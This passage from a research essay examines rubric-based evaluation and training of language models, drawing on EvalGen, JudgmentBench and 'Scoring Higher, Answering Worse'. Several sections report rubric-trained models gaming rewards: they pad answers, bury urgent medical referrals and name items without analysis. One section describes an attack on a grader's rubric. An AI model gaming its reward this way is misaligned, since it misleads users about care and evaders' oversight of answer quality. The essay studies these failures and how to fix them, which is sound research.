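| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The pediatrician might well prefer the short answer, because a worried parent may not read far enough to find the urgent advice in the long one. But no criterion covers the order of the advice, so training favors the long answer.

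Adding the missing criterion might not be enough. If "opens with the urgent advice" has a weight of 3, the long answer still wins by 10/13 to 9/13. The new criterion needs a weight of more than 4 to outweigh the advice on temperature and fluids. The pediatrician therefore has to notice what makes the short answer better and work out how much it matters compared with the other criteria.

### How grading changed people's criteria

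*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied how people arrive at their criteria. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen does not train the model, but its users also have to put their standards into words.

GPT-4 first reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, which can be short programs or instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades. A report card then shows what share of the bad outputs the checks caught and what share of the good ones they wrongly failed.

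Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, but no hashtags. Six participants started by asking for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for more, and two graded some outputs first.

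Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria because grading had shown them kinds of bad output they had not anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants initially failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said that "it's hard to know until you see it".

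Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. In the preprint of the study, one participant who had graded outputs first reported finding rules that were not in the prompt. Another participant, who had not graded outputs first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

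When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with ratings from 1 to 6. The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen. It shows that criteria can drift within an hour, but not how often this happens or how far they drift over months of work.

### Discovering a standard or adjusting it to the machine

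Criteria can drift because evaluators discover what they wanted all along or adjust their standards to what the model produces. The participant who had never thought about "#Nike" was probably discovering a preference. The change to the proper noun rule is harder to interpret, because the two participants may have realized that other entities could be useful, or may have become used to the model's mistakes, much as the dog trainers judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before.

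Evaluators can also adjust their standards to what the grader can check. Shankar and colleagues report in the preprint that when EvalGen found no good check for a criterion, participants deleted the criterion without complaint. This does no harm if the criterion was unimportant, but if participants still cared about it, the remaining checks covered less than they wanted.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep raising questions about the standard. They did not test how much of the drift was discovery, but researchers could do so in several ways:

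- They could randomly assign evaluators to grade a strong or a weak model, then have everyone grade the same new outputs. If the people who saw the weak model passed more of these outputs, they had probably lowered their standards to fit it.
- They could ask people who had loosened a rule to compare an output that meets the old rule with one that meets only the new rule. Someone who still prefers the first output has changed the passing grade but not what they consider better.
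- They could have people compare outputs that differ only on a criterion they had deleted. If people consistently chose the output that met it, they had probably deleted the criterion because of the grader.

Reading the model's outputs may have changed what some evaluators want. They could sincerely describe the change as discovering what they already wanted, so researchers would also need a record of the evaluators' choices from before they saw those outputs.

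Changing a rubric to suit a grader doesn't have to change the standard behind it. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) adapted guidelines that people had used to label diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. An AI model followed the guidelines to label ten abstracts, and software compared its labels with expert-approved ones. An AI then found the most common kind of disagreement and added a rule to the guidelines to resolve it. One new rule was to label each condition in a list such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" when the list described a patient. The process repeated until the labels were good enough or stopped improving.

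Kim and colleagues report that refining the guidelines this way brought the AI's labels closer to the experts', though with much room for improvement. The experts' labels stayed the same throughout, so the rewriting changed only how the guidelines expressed the experts' standard. EvalGen's users had no fixed set of labels to match, because they could revise their grades along with their criteria.

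### Comparing rubrics with experts' overall judgments

Experts may recognize good work without being able to list what makes it good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. On some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers with rubrics that legal experts had written, and on others they picked the better answer in each pair.

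When the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments on each task, the comparisons nearly always recovered the intended order of the three levels, and the rubrics rarely did. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Individual judgments matched the intended order 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% of the time with rubrics, and combining them widened this gap. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubric scores.

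The rubrics separated the levels poorly, partly because answers from different levels got the same score on about three-quarters of the criteria. But the comparisons may have had an unfair advantage, since the better answers tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that share of the advantage, comparisons would have matched the intended order roughly 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. The researchers do not treat all of this effect as bias, because length may be a legitimate sign of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer covers more exceptions.

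The lawyers did not write the rubrics they used, so the study does not show how well experts can express their own standards. Experts can also interpret the same rubric differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts applied different assumptions and thresholds even when they scored business ideas using the same written score levels.

AI graders can miss serious faults even with a detailed rubric. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes a Polish study in which an AI grader received an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The grader gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

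More detailed criteria do not necessarily help. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting an overall rubric into parts did not consistently bring AI graders closer to people's judgments. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI graders agreed with one another about as well with only the official answer (0.888, where 1 is perfect agreement) as with the full rubric (0.880). For questions with an official answer, that answer seems to contribute more to that agreement than the criteria do.

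Who writes the rubric also matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), describes a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing AI-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The AI-written rubrics focused on features such as format and length and neglected unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible or safe. People also leave many of their expectations unstated. In a set of rubrics that experts wrote for research reports, 39.4% of the criteria covered things users would expect but had not requested.

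### Higher scores and worse answers

Rubrics can still be a better training signal than a single overall rating. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with rubrics outperformed those trained on overall ratings in medicine and science. Chen and colleagues describe a method that turned each instruction into a checklist. It was the only method tested that improved the model on every benchmark.

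Some gains also appear on tests that don't use rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training in science raised scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, from 41.1 to 44.7 for a small model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for a larger one. Rubric training in medicine did not improve either model's score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

The same paper found a much bigger problem with the medical advice. It scored the small model on two sets of criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. After training, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each case. But it fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care when they need it. The trained model wrote four times as much as before. When told "My baby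 has a fever," it produced about 10,900 characters and failed both of the agreed criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The paper traces much of this decline to adding up the points, which lets a model make up for missing important advice by including easier items. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

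Grouping the criteria reduces this problem. Suppose the pediatrician groups "says when to get medical care" (weight 4) with "opens with the urgent advice" (weight 3), and an answer gets the 7 points only if it meets both. The other three criteria form a second group worth 6 points. The long answer now gets 6/13 and the short one 7/13. In the paper, grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost score. The full method, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the small model's score on the agreed criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

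Mahmoud and colleagues found that the grader and the rubric can each cause problems. They trained a model with a weak grader and used three stronger AI models to check the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. In the medical training run, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In many of the cases rejected, the criterion required two things and the weak grader had accepted an answer with only one.

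Even with the better grader, the trained medical model was worse in other ways. AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and in the rubrics the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault.

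In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off within the rubric itself. The total score rose while scores for some aspects of quality fell. To reduce this trade-off, they compared answers with each other on each aspect separately.

These results do not mean that rubric training always makes answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's. Both studies also used automatically generated rubrics for their medical training, and experts might have written better ones. However, physicians wrote the case-specific criteria that failed to reveal the decline in medical advice, so having experts write the rubrics does not solve the problem by itself.

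### Goodhart's law and value capture

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them to control the economy. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. The medical rubrics are an example. Mentioning fluids may be a sign of a careful answer when nobody is rewarded for it, but a model that is rewarded for it can learn to mention fluids without being careful about anything else.

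The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) examines how measures affect the people who use them, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the measure. Nguyen argues that people often start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, and let that version take over their decisions. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about steps, even when rest would do them more good. Institutions need measures that work for many people in many settings, so the measures leave out details that matter to particular people. A person who adopts such a measure as their own value stops adjusting that value to their own life.

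Value capture would be a more serious problem for oversight than a model that games a rubric. A pediatrician who sees the long answer get full marks can still object that it buries the urgent advice. But if years of scoring had taught the pediatrician to think of a good answer as one that covers every item, they would no longer see a problem. Researchers who checked the rubric against the pediatrician's overall judgment would also find nothing wrong, because the two would agree.

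There is little evidence that this has happened to people who evaluate AI. The closest example in the EvalGen study is a participant who twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, but said they did not think the output was bad. Their own standard was still separate from the rule they were applying. The people trained to compare clips by partial return likewise followed the rule without fully agreeing with it. Yang and colleagues also cite studies showing the reverse influence, in which graders' overall impressions affected their scores on individual criteria.

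These studies were too short to rule out value capture, which Nguyen describes as a change in what guides a person's decisions. The ultimatum game gives some reason for concern, because people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers after training ended. To test for value capture, researchers could ask evaluators to compare pairs of answers without a rubric before they start a job and again several months later. Some pairs should differ in ways the rubric leaves out, such as the order of the advice. If evaluators who used the rubric stopped noticing these differences, while colleagues who made only overall comparisons still noticed them, the rubric would be the likely cause.

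According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published work on rubric training usually reports the kind of rubric score that the training is designed to raise. This may only be a convenient way to compare methods, but it could gradually lead researchers themselves to equate a higher rubric score with a better answer.

### The case for explicit criteria

People can inspect, dispute and correct a written criterion. A colleague who reads the pediatrician's rubric can point out that it omits the order of the advice, and another can argue that fluids deserve less weight. If the pediatrician had only picked the better of two answers, neither colleague would know what to challenge. Yang and colleagues defend rubrics on similar grounds, even though comparisons did better in their study. A rubric can show why one answer scored higher, while a set of combined preferences is hard to break down into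 reasons.

The studies that found faults in rubric training also relied on this advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 12,956 rubric items and see that most rewarded answers for including something. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could change how the criteria were combined without changing their wording, and detected the harm with a different set of written criteria. Overall judgments were less informative. When two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, and their choices alone do not show why they disagreed.

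Researchers can still learn something about overall impressions from experiments. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, which let them estimate how strongly length was associated with the lawyers' choices. But they first had to suspect that length mattered and then collect 300 more comparisons, whereas anyone can read a rubric and see whether it awards points for length.

People may not inspect a rubric even when they can. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so few people could read them all. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a grader's accuracy by up to 27.9% in a chosen area without affecting its performance on standard benchmarks. If a developer had already trained a model on that grader's choices, restoring the original rubric would not undo the training.

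Evaluators can also agree on a clear criterion but interpret it differently. Two EvalGen users had a rule against hashtags, and both got a program that looked for the # symbol. One wanted only the symbol removed, so the program worked. The other did not want the model to extract anything named in a hashtag, so "Nike" should have failed even without the symbol. More grading could not fix this because all the candidate programs implemented the same interpretation. Several participants wanted to read and choose the programs themselves. They found AI graders harder to trust, partly because they could not edit them as easily.

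Evaluators who provide both criteria and overall judgments can use each to correct the other. An evaluator could compare two answers before seeing their rubric scores, then explain any disagreement with those scores. The pediatrician's explanation that parents need the urgent advice first could then become a new criterion, which colleagues could challenge. *SoK* suggests a related approach in which graders compare each answer with reference answers and give a reason for each criterion, but notes that nobody has tested it.
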